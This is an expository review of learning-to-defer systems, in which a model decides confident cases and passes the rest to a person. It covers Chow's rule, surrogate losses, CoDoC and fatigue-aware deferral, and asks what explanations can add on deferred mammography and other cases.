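# Explanations for people who decide the cases a machine-learning model hands over

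## Background: three ways to share decisions, and three things an explanation can be about

Some organizations let a machine-learning model decide the cases it can handle with confidence and leave the rest to a person. The person's cases are then harder on average than before. The software's designer has to choose what to show beside each case: the model's answer, an explanation of how the model reached it, help with the case itself, or nothing.

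From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites in Germany's breast cancer screening program could read mammograms in a viewer called Vara MG. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the viewer in detail. The software tags about 60% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It classes about another 1.5% as highly suspicious, and if the radiologist has read one of these as harmless, it shows an alert and marks the suspicious region. The remaining scans, nearly four in ten, get neither a tag nor an alert. The software computes a score for these scans too, but does not show it because the model is not confident. A radiologist reading such a scan might want to see the score anyway, a map of the regions that raised it, a few similar earlier scans, or a line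 on why the software could not classify this one, though she might do best with none of these.

Here, a *model* is a program that has learned from labelled examples, and its *prediction* is the answer it gives for a new case. Many models attach a probability to the answer, called the model's *confidence*. Vara's models score each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), so a score near either end indicates high confidence. *Calibration* is how well these probabilities match the facts. Among all the cases where a calibrated model's confidence is 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. A calibrated model can still be useless. About 6.2 in every 1,000 women in the German study turned out to have cancer, so a model that gave every woman a 0.62% chance would be well calibrated but could not distinguish the women with cancer from those without it.

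*Deferral* means passing a case to a person instead of letting the model decide it. The *deferral rule* is the part of the system that chooses which cases to pass on, and the *deferral status* is the message telling the person that the model has done so. The simplest deferral rule uses only the model's confidence and defers cases where it falls between two thresholds. Many papers instead use the terms "reject option" or *selective prediction* for a model that answers some cases and withholds an answer on others. Strictly, those terms cover only what the model does, not who decides the remaining cases.

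Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that a deferral rule should not rely on the model's confidence alone. They proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the rule on the accuracy of both the model and the person. Their example is a skin cancer model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. A rule based on confidence would send all of these to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should decide them. The doctor may also have *private information*, meaning knowledge about the case that is not in the model's input, such as the result of an extra test. That is a reason to defer more often than a rule based only on the model's confidence would.

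### Three ways to share the decisions

In the most familiar arrangement, the person decides every case and sees the model's advice every time. Judges in the United States often work this way when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, with a computed risk score for each defendant (Noti and Chen, 2022, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*). Some screening clinics do the same with mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) calls this a concurrent overlay, in which every radiologist sees the software's marks during the routine read.

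Under deferral, the person decides only the cases the model passes on, and the model's answer is final on the others. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated this with an earlier version of the Vara software in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. They kept the software's confident answers and, for the remaining cases, used the decisions radiologists had originally made without AI. Deferral could also be used for chest X-rays. In the studies pooled in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, software sorted about 42% of images on average without a radiologist.

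A middle way is to have the person decide every case but see the model's advice on only some of them. Noti and Chen built such a system for the pretrial task. The person first estimates the risk unaided, and the system shows its own estimate only if it is likely to improve on that first guess. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) add a limit on the share of cases where the system may reveal its information. It should pick the cases where seeing the information would most reduce the person's expected error. Unlike deferral, they note, their system allocates information rather than authority over the decision, which stays with the person. The German deployment of Vara also belongs here because a radiologist still read every scan, although the simulation of the same company's software belongs under deferral.

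A result from one of these arrangements may not hold in another, partly because the mix of cases differs. A person who sees every case, with advice from a model that is right nine times in ten, can do well by mostly following that advice. Deferral removes the cases the model handles well, and mostly following its advice on the rest may do real damage. The model's mistakes on the cases it keeps also matter more. In the German study, radiologists found 20 cancers among scans that the software had tagged normal, and under full deferral nobody would have looked at those scans.

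People may also behave differently once they know where a case came from. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, point out that most earlier work on deferral assumed that a person is exactly as accurate inside the team as when working alone. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation depends on this assumption, which spared them from guessing how radiologists would react to the software. Their figures therefore don't show what effect a tag, a warning or an explanation would have. Bondi and colleagues treat the deferral status and the model's prediction as two separate messages, so that a designer can show either, both or neither. Showing neither may still give the person information. For example, a radiologist who knows how Vara works can infer from a missing tag that the model was not confident the scan was normal.

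### What explanations look like

*Feature attribution* marks the parts of the input that most influenced the model's output. This might be a heat map over one patch of tissue on a mammogram, or a set of highlighted words in a contract. LIME and SHAP, which appear often in this literature, are both feature attribution methods (*Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, 2025).

Example-based explanations show other cases alongside the one being decided, such as three past scans that resemble the current one, each with its diagnosis. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) used a variant with people who checked legal claims against non-disclosure agreements. The participants saw the training examples that had most influenced the model's answer, which may not be the ones that look most similar to a reader.

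A *counterfactual explanation* shows the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, with 4,000 euros more in yearly income, the applicant would have got the loan. Written reasons put an explanation into sentences, such as "the bank's model refused the loan mainly because the credit history is short." *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) combines the two. A language model receives the original case and the altered version, and must list and describe the features that differ. This adds a step between the model being explained and the text, and mistakes can enter there.

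These forms also differ in how much skill readers need. *Comparables XAI* (2026) notes that developers designed many of the standard techniques for engineers and data scientists, and that reading them takes some skill with graphs, numbers and logical notation. Readers need less of that skill to understand examples.

### Three questions an explanation may answer

An explanation's subject is separate from its form, and it probably matters more for a deferred case such as the untagged mammogram.

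An explanation can be about why the model gives a scan the score it does. A developer needs this kind of explanation to check the model. If the heat map highlights a label in the corner of the image instead of tissue, the model has picked up a quirk of one clinic's equipment and may fail at the next clinic. Leibig and colleagues worried about such shortcuts and tested their software on two screening sites that had supplied none of its training data. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest also giving explanations to the deferral rule as extra input, on the theory that an odd explanation is a sign of a wrong prediction. Explanations used this way don't have to be clear to a person.

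An *explanation of the deferral* instead gives the reason the case came to a person. The reason might be that the score fell between the two thresholds, that the image is unlike anything in the training data, or that radiologists have a better record than the model on dense tissue. A heat map of the model's prediction could not show the last of these, because it depends on the radiologists as well as on the model's uncertainty. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) work on a simple class of models with a reject option. For each rejected case, they compute the smallest set of input features that is enough to account for the rejection, with the aim of supporting informed human intervention. Such work is rare. As of July 2025, *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* identified only one earlier paper that explained rejections.

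Such explanations are clearly useful to whoever maintains the deferral rule, who could use them to notice, for example, that it defers every scan from one machine. Whether they help the person deciding the case is less certain and depends on their content. "The image is blurred" gives that person a reason to take another image, but "the score was 0.43" doesn't suggest any action.

The third question is what in the case bears on the right answer, and this is mostly what the person deciding needs to know. Help with this question is *guidance*. It can be evidence for and against each possible answer, given with a recommended answer or instead of one. For the mammogram, guidance might be the image from the previous screening round with the changed region marked. For a contract, it might be the clause about sharing information with third parties. Guidance can be sound even when the model's prediction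 is wrong, and a system can give it when there is no prediction to show.

One display may serve more than one of these purposes. Highlighted words in a contract show what influenced the model, but a reviewer may use them just to find the relevant clause. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also suggest that seeing the model's reasoning on cases it has probably got wrong might help the reviewer work out why it erred and avoid the same error. But showing that reasoning usually reveals the model's answer, which is probably wrong, and people tend to anchor on an answer once they have seen it. Only experiments can determine which effect is larger.

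### Reliance, team accuracy and the kinds of evidence

*Overreliance* means following the model when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers call avoiding both *appropriate reliance*. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that researchers do not agree on how to measure it. One common measure of overreliance counts how often a person's final answer matches a wrong prediction, but the person might have made the same mistake alone. A stricter method is to collect one answer before the advice and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method and counts overreliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. This method cannot measure reliance in cases where the person and the model agree from the start. According to *Measuring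 and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies do not measure reliance and instead compare the team's accuracy with that of the person alone.

All of these reliance measures apply only when a person receives advice. When the model defers a case and the person sees no prediction, they have nothing to follow or reject, so accuracy is the natural thing to measure.

*Complementary performance* means that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) made this the test for explanations, rather than the easier test of whether people do better with the model than without it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementary performance as a yes-or-no property of one team on one task and dataset, so the property does not measure how much the team gained.

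Under deferral, a team can pass this test without any explanation. In an invented example, a model decides 70 cases out of 100 and gets 68 right, and a person gets 24 of the other 30 right, so the team scores 92. The model alone would have got 19 of those 30 right, for a total of 87, and the person alone would have got 64 of the model's 70 right, for a total of 88. The whole gain comes from dividing the cases between them. If an explanation then raises the person's score from 24 to 26, it adds two correct decisions, and this effect can be seen only by comparing the team with one that uses the same deferral rule and no explanation.

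Four kinds of evidence bear on whether explanations add anything. Theory can show what a deferral rule or a piece of information could achieve, given assumptions about the person. Computational tests on stored data, sometimes with simulated people, can establish that an explanation matches what the model computes or that a new deferral rule picks better cases, but no real person reads the explanation and acts on it. Controlled experiments ask people to decide cases and vary what they see, so a difference in accuracy has a fairly clear cause. Their participants are seldom specialists, though, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Studies of deployed systems involve the intended users and real consequences, but their comparisons are harder to interpret. The German radiologists chose when to open the Vara viewer. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and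 went back to their old software for the rest, so Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis and correct for the radiologists' choices.

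## Theory: how a system chooses which cases go to a person

A mammogram goes untagged in the Vara viewer when its score falls between two thresholds. The oldest theory of deferral is about where to set such thresholds. Later work replaced the thresholds by comparing the model with the person who would get the case.

### Chow's rule

A pattern recognition system that may refuse to answer usually makes fewer mistakes the more often it refuses. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the rule that gives the best trade-off between the two. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the version with costs. A wrong answer costs 1, and a deferral costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, letting the model decide costs $1-p$ on average. The system should defer when that is more than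 $c$, which is the same as

$$p < 1 - c.$$

Suppose a wrong decision on an insurance claim costs the company 500 euros and a review by an employee costs 50. Then $c$ is 0.1, and the system should defer every claim on which the model's confidence is below 90%. If the model answers a yes-or-no question with a score between 0 and 1, this rule gives two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.9, and the system defers the cases that score between them. A clinic that considers a missed cancer worse than a false alarm would lower the bottom threshold, so that the model clears fewer women without a radiologist.

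Some designers fix the share of cases the system may defer, then set the threshold to match. This is easier for a clinic that knows how many hours its radiologists have but can't put a number on the harm of a missed tumor.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. For instance, a model that is overconfident only when it answers "no cancer" needs a stricter threshold for that answer.

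The other weakness is that the constant $c$ has to cover both the person's time and the chance that the person gets the case wrong. One number can do that only if the person is equally reliable on every case.

### Comparing the model with the person

Madras and colleagues put the person's actual mistakes in place of the constant. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system defers case $i$ and 0 if the model decides it. Let $y_i$ be the right answer, and let $\ell$ be the penalty for an answer, which is larger the worse the answer is. The loss of the whole system, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

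$$\sum_i \Big( (1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, \text{model's answer}_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, \text{person's answer}_i) \Big).$$

Each case adds only the penalty of whoever decides it. Madras and colleagues prove that Chow's older cost model is a special case of their formula, in which the person's penalty is the same on every case and the second term becomes a fixed penalty per deferral.

When the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the loss counts mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the ideal rule is in that case. Take all the cases that have the same input $x$. The model can do no better on them than to give the most probable answer, which is right with probability $\max_y P(y \mid x)$. The person is right on them with some other probability. The system makes the fewest mistakes if it defers whenever

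$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

The rule does not require an explanation of why the person is right. A doctor who has talked to the patient has private information, and her record on cases with model input $x$ reflects its value. But the rule cannot distinguish between those cases, so it defers all of them or none, even if her information will help on only some.

The person's time can be added back to the rule as a separate penalty. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal rule for a model that already exists and will not change: defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least $c$, where $c$ is only the penalty for asking the expert.

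Madras and colleagues also considered fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer cases from that group, even when it is unsure. Because records of real decisions are hard to get, they tested this on partly synthetic data with three simulated decision-makers: one accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent.

### An example with 1,000 cases

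In an invented example, 1,000 cases fall into three groups that the deferral rule can distinguish. The model is well calibrated, so its confidence in each group equals its accuracy there. In group C, the person has information that the model lacks.

| Group | Cases | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 686 (98%) | 665 (95%) |
| B | 200 | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |
| C | 100 | 85 (85%) | 97 (97%) |
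| All | 1,000 | 931 | 902 |

The model is least confident on B, so a threshold between 80% and 85% sends B to the person. The team then gets 686 + 140 + 85 = 911 cases right, 20 fewer than the 931 the model gets right alone. Raising the threshold above 85% sends C as well and brings the total to 923, still below 931. Above 98%, everything goes to the person and the total is 902. So no confidence threshold here does better than deferring nothing.

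The ideal rule compares the two columns and defers only C. That gives 686 + 160 + 97 = 943, which is more than either the model or the person gets alone, and it sends the person half as many cases as deferring B would.

Deferral also means something different under each rule. A confidence threshold defers cases where the model's confidence is low, while the ideal rule defers cases where the person has a better record than the model. The model would have got 85 of the 100 cases in C right, so a person who took deferral to mean that the model is probably wrong would be mistaken about most of them.

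Even the ideal rule leaves information unused, because it can only choose between the model's answer and the person's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four labels is right. The model has only the first fact, perhaps something about the patient's vital signs, and the doctor has only the second, from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the four labels down to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. A system that picks one of them to decide is also right half the time, whatever rule it uses. Anyone with both facts would always be right. In the paper, the doctor passes her fact to a second model, which then decides. Passing the model's fact to the doctor would work just as well in this example.

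### Training the rule

Each training case needs the input, the right answer and the answer a person gave. For chest X-rays, *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) suggests taking the right answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the person's answer from another radiologist who had no part in the consensus. Such data are expensive to collect.

The obvious loss, the number of mistakes (or "0-1 loss"), is hard to train on. A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Most small changes leave the number of mistakes the same, and occasionally one flips a case and the number jumps, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the parameters. Deferral adds a second difficulty, because the best deferral rule depends on where the model is accurate, and the best model depends on which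 cases it will have to decide.

Researchers get around the first problem with a *surrogate loss*, a smooth formula that stands in for the count. Madras and colleagues let the rule output a probability of deferring and minimized the expected loss, but according to Mozannar and colleagues this tends to train badly in practice. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that distinguishes ten diagnoses gets eleven outputs, which a standard formula turns into probabilities $q$ that add up to 1. If the right answer is $y$ and the person's answer was $m$, the loss on the case is

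$$-\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}$ is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the model for putting probability on the right answer. The second rewards it for putting probability on "defer", but only on cases the person got right. Because the outputs share a total of 1, the two rewards compete.

Mozannar and Sontag calculated the outputs that minimize the loss. The output for each answer is that answer's true probability divided by $1 + P(\text{person right} \mid x)$, and the output for "defer" is $P(\text{person right} \mid x)$ divided by the same number. For a case in group C, the model's best answer gets 0.85/1.97 = 0.43 and deferral gets 0.97/1.97 = 0.49, so the system defers. In group B the figures are 0.47 and 0.41, so the model keeps the case. A surrogate whose minimum gives the ideal rule is called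 *consistent*.

The consistency guarantee applies to models flexible enough to represent any function. Real models are more limited, and for them it matters whether the model and the rule are trained together. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with a majority that is hard for the model and a minority that is easy. The model can only separate answers with a straight line, and the person is always right on the majority. When the model is trained by itself, it has to fit everyone with one line and fits neither group. If it were trained together with the rule, it could fit the minority well and leave the majority to the person.

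Their own surrogate does not reliably find such solutions. Mozannar and colleagues built a synthetic problem in which a straight-line model and a straight-line deferral rule together make no mistakes, and every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair. They then proved that even when a perfect pair exists, no fast algorithm can reliably find one that does noticeably better than a coin flip, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems that most experts believe to be different, are the same. The proof uses a person who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only when the model predicts "yes" and the rule leaves the case to the model, so finding a good pair means finding the overlap of two half-spaces, which was already known to be hard. Without deferral, a perfect straight-line model is easy to find whenever one exists.

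An exact method nevertheless exists for problems of moderate size. Mozannar and colleagues write the search as a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimization problem with a linear goal and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training case gets two yes-or-no (1 or 0) variables, "deferred" and "model wrong". The model's mistake counts only if the case is not deferred, so counting these mistakes means multiplying "model wrong" by "not deferred", which is not linear. But for yes-or-no variables this product equals "model wrong" minus "deferred", or zero if that is negative, and linear constraints can express this. Commercial software then finds the straight-line pair with the fewest mistakes on the training data. The designer can add constraints, such as a maximum share of deferrals or equal error rates across demographic groups.

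For larger problems they offer a new surrogate that does find a perfect pair if the model and the rule can represent one. They could neither prove nor disprove that it is also consistent in Mozannar and Sontag's sense. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses that gap by proposing losses with both properties.

Joint training does less to make the model accurate on cases it learns to leave to someone else. Mozannar and Sontag include a weight that lets the designer make cases the person gets right count less in the model's training. If the system later shows the person a prediction on a deferred case, it may therefore be one that training partly neglected. Madras and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to keep the deferral rule's training signal from reaching the predictor, so that it stays a good predictor by itself.

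The problem does not come up when the model is fixed and only the rule is trained. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls this the two-stage scenario, as opposed to a single stage in which both are trained together. The two-stage approach is often the only practical choice, since retraining a large model can cost too much, and a hospital that buys diagnostic software usually can't retrain it at all.

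### Limited time, and more than one person to ask

A hospital with two radiologists cannot defer every scan on which they would do slightly better than the model. Mozannar and colleagues therefore add a limit $\beta$ on the share of cases the system may defer. Pugnana and colleagues study a more general setting, in which the person contributes information. They prove that the best choice under such a limit is to rank the cases by how much consulting the person is expected to reduce the loss, and to consult the person on the top share $\beta$. In the example, each case deferred from C adds 0.12 correct decisions on average, while each one deferred from A or B lowers the expected number. If the person has time for only 50 cases, the system should send 50 from C, for an expected total of 937 correct decisions.

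A limit on the average share of cases deferred doesn't prevent a backlog at busy times. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a queue of questions that a language model has passed to experts, with costs for wrong answers, reviews and waiting. The best policy defers a question when the expected cost of the language model's answer is higher than the full cost of one more deferral, including the longer waits it causes for later questions. The same question may therefore go to an expert when the queue is short but not when it is long. Because the experts in this model are always right, the policy is close to Chow's rule with a $c$ that changes with the length of the queue.

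Their system also has to learn, while running, how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence. It gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the question, and only after the expert has answered. If it overestimates the model's accuracy early on, it stops deferring and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far, which makes the system defer more at the start. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account helped when the experts were slow, but made no difference when they answered every question before the next one arrived.

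When several people are available, the rule must also choose among them. Ideally, the case goes to whichever of the people and the model has the lowest expected loss, including the cost of asking. Training is again the difficult part. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the earlier surrogates for several experts extend the ones for a single expert and share their failure to find a perfect solution when one exists. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) combines this problem with the previous one. Its system learns during operation what each person or model is good at and keeps each within its own long-run workload limit.

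Some cases need more than one opinion. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) gives the example of cancer treatment, where a reliable decision may take a radiologist, a pathologist and an oncologist. It describes methods that send a case to the best few experts together. Montreuil also studied deliberate attacks, since someone who can alter the inputs could steer cases to the weakest expert or flood the experts with work. His research plan still listed how to adapt when experts come and go during the day as an open question.

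### People whose accuracy changes

All of these rules need an estimate of how often the person is right, and most treat that rate as fixed. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual load. In their method, the person's accuracy depends on a workload counter that rises with each deferral. In one of their settings, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, and then falls toward 70%. Because deferring a case now can make the person less accurate later in the day, the system has to plan ahead and save some of the person's more accurate hours for the cases that need them most.

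On four image datasets, this gave higher accuracy than existing methods at the same share of deferrals. However, the tired people were simulated with the same kind of curve that the method assumes. The simulation also assumes that a blurred, ambiguous image tires a person no more than an easy one, which is doubtful when the system selects cases for being hard.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) let the person's chance of being right depend on the time as well as the case, without assuming a particular curve. The ideal rule is otherwise unchanged. Their system estimates this chance with a network that takes as input, at each step, whether the person got the last checked case right. The changes can be large. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, fell from 83% in the early morning to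 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues tested the system on everyday photographs, with simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy dropped most sharply, the person and the model together got 93.7% right, compared with 90.4% under a rule that ignored time. They then replaced the simulated answers with the 200 that each annotator had really given, in the original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last is too small to distinguish from chance with so few answers. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because real answers also reflect which pictures people find difficult. In a further test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated the radiologists' drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain is a poor guide to what would happen in a real hospital.

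Most of the benefit came from the usual pattern over a session, which the system had learned in training. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but it exists only for deferred cases. A system that has stopped deferring to a tired person therefore cannot detect her recovery unless it occasionally sends her a case. Mou and colleagues also warn that an employer could use such a record of someone's mistakes to monitor them.

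### CoDoC: a deferral rule for existing medical software

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) applied these ideas to diagnostic software that a hospital cannot modify. It describes CoDoC, a system developed at Google and DeepMind. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC does not use images, only the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, for each past case. From these it estimates whether the model or the clinician has been more reliable at each score, weighting missed disease against false alarms according to the clinic's priorities. It defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better on this weighted comparison.

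Leibig and colleagues had searched directly for the pair of thresholds that worked best on past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues found that when there are few past cases, many different pairs do equally well on them, and the data don't show which will work on new patients. CoDoC smooths the estimates first, so that a few odd cases cannot move the thresholds. The two methods gave almost the same results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on small ones.

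The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months, at two English screening centers. In England two readers look at each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. CoDoC defers to this full double reading. Along with specificity, the table gives *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom the system flags. CoDoC has two settings, depending on which of these measures the clinic wants to improve.

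| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The first setting reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) repeat the figure in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20% (from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%). The second setting finds more cancers but would raise false positives from 3.9% of healthy women to 4.9%. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse than that of double reading because the difference is within a margin of five percentage points.

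In a test with a different manufacturer's model and 7,074 examinations from New York, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9%, with the same sensitivity and 53% fewer readings. That test set had only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figure is rough.

The results for tuberculosis show when deferral does not help. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays of 23,954 people from three centers in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing, with readings by radiologists and scores from five commercial programs. CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over three of the programs but did not improve on the other two, which were the most accurate. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, they gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing it to defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. The gain was still close to zero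 because, for those two programs, the score contained almost no information about where the radiologists would do better.

A rule that uses only the model's confidence score is weaker than the ideal rule, which uses the whole case. In the 1,000-case example, comparing accuracy at each score is enough to find group C, because the model's confidence is 85% in C and 80% in B. If it were 80% in both, a rule like CoDoC's could not separate the two groups, but a rule that also used the image or an explanation of the prediction might.

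### What replaying old decisions assumes

No clinician in these tests received a deferred case, and the readings were years old. When CoDoC kept a case, Dvijotham and colleagues scored the model's answer, and when it deferred, they scored the clinicians' original decisions. Mou and colleagues did the same with the annotators' 200 answers. This procedure, evaluation by replay, is inexpensive, puts no patient at risk, and lets researchers compare hundreds of deferral rules on the same cases.

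Dvijotham and colleagues' work rests on the same assumption as Leibig and colleagues' simulation, that people decide a deferred case as they would any other. So do the training losses, because they also use people's recorded answers. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed independent readings, and call for studies with clinicians who work alongside the system.

There are several reasons to doubt it. The English readers saw the usual mix of women, about 16 in 1,000 of whom had cancer. A reader who gets only the deferred scans sees few plainly normal ones. She might become more suspicious and recall more healthy women, or she might take more care over each scan because there are fewer of them. She may tire sooner on a list with no easy cases. And if she knows that the model could not decide, she may trust her own first impression less. Bondi and colleagues tested this last possibility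 in an experiment.

Even a modest change in the person's accuracy would matter. In the 1,000-case example, deferring C gains 12 correct decisions because the person gets 97% of those cases right. If she got only 91% right when they were deferred to her, half the gain would disappear, and at 85% all of it would. If something shown beside the case raised her accuracy to 99%, the gain would be 14. The gain calculated by replay would be 12 in all of these scenarios.

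## Theory: what information can help the person once a case is deferred

Whatever appears beside a deferred case may change how often the person gets it right. Giacchetta and colleagues measure the change as the *value of information*. Let $r_0(x)$ be a person's expected error on cases with input $x$ when the system shows nothing extra, and $r_1(x)$ the expected error when it shows a particular piece of information. The value of that information is

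$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x).$$

The value of the information is negative if it misleads people more than it helps them. It can never exceed $r_0(x)$, the person's error without the information. In group C of the 1,000-case example, the person is already right 97% of the time, so the information can add at most 3 correct decisions per 100 cases. A confidence threshold that sent group B to the person would leave far more room for improvement, because she gets 60 of those 200 cases wrong.

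### Ideal reasoners and real ones

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, imagine an ideal reasoner to work out the most that an explanation could achieve. She knows how often every combination of input, prediction and right answer occurs, and she always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In their example, she is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient and 0.5 for no biopsy, so she orders one whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

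Let $X$ be the input, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $Z$ an explanation that software computes from those two. Let $R$ be the ideal reasoner's average payoff, with her information as a subscript. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

An ideal radiologist who has the mammogram gains nothing from a heat map explaining the model's prediction, because she could have computed the heat map herself. If she has all of the model's input, she gains nothing from the prediction either. She also gains nothing from being told whether the case was deferred if the deferral rule uses only that input.

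The result depends on the doctor being able to see all of the model's input. If some of it is hidden from her, an explanation can give even an ideal reasoner new information. The result also depends on the reasoner knowing the statistics perfectly. Three past scans with their diagnoses add nothing to what an ideal reasoner knows, but a real radiologist may never have seen them.

Nobody reasons like this, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the result to make the narrower point that anyone who expects an explanation to help is assuming that the reader falls short of the ideal, and should be able to say how she does. She may misread the case, or a full reading may take too much effort. A marked region on a mammogram could then draw her attention to something she overlooked. This can work just as well on a deferred case with no prediction.

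Alternatively, she may judge the probabilities correctly but choose carelessly, perhaps because she is in a hurry. An explanation might then help her judge whether the prediction is right and how much weight to give it. This benefit disappears if the system withholds the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about how the model's answers relate to the truth has no basis for judging an explanation. She would need a direct statement, such as "on cases like this one the model is right 85% of the time."

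Guo, Ustun and Hullman also describe a check that a designer can run before building an explanation. It compares the ideal reasoner's payoff when her only information is the person's unaided decision with her payoff when she has the full input. The difference is the most that an explanation could add to what the person already gets out of the case. They applied the check to two older experiments. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, and explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the 7-point gain came from highlighting words at random, so much of the benefit probably had little to do with which words the model used. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations contained almost nothing that the unaided decisions lacked, and accuracy changed by between −2 and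 +1 points.

The check needs the same data as learning to defer, so a designer could run it on the deferred cases alone. That would be worth doing because a person who misses a lot across all cases may miss little on the deferred ones, or the reverse.

### Private information

When a person outperforms a model on some cases, it is usually because she knows more about them. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) gives examples. A judge who has a computed risk score has also watched the trial and dealt with the defendant and the lawyers. A doctor may know which diseases run in the patient's family, or have read the part of the medical history that exists only on paper. Models can also have information that the person lacks, such as genome data that no doctor could read through.

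Private information justifies deferral only if the person uses it well. A judge who reads too much into a defendant's manner has more information than the model but may still make worse decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest testing this by giving the ideal reasoner the model's input, then adding the person's decisions. If the reasoner's payoff rises, the decisions must reflect information that is not in the input. In practice, they have to group similar images to estimate these payoffs, so a radiologist with no private information would also pass the test if she noticed details in the image that the grouping loses.

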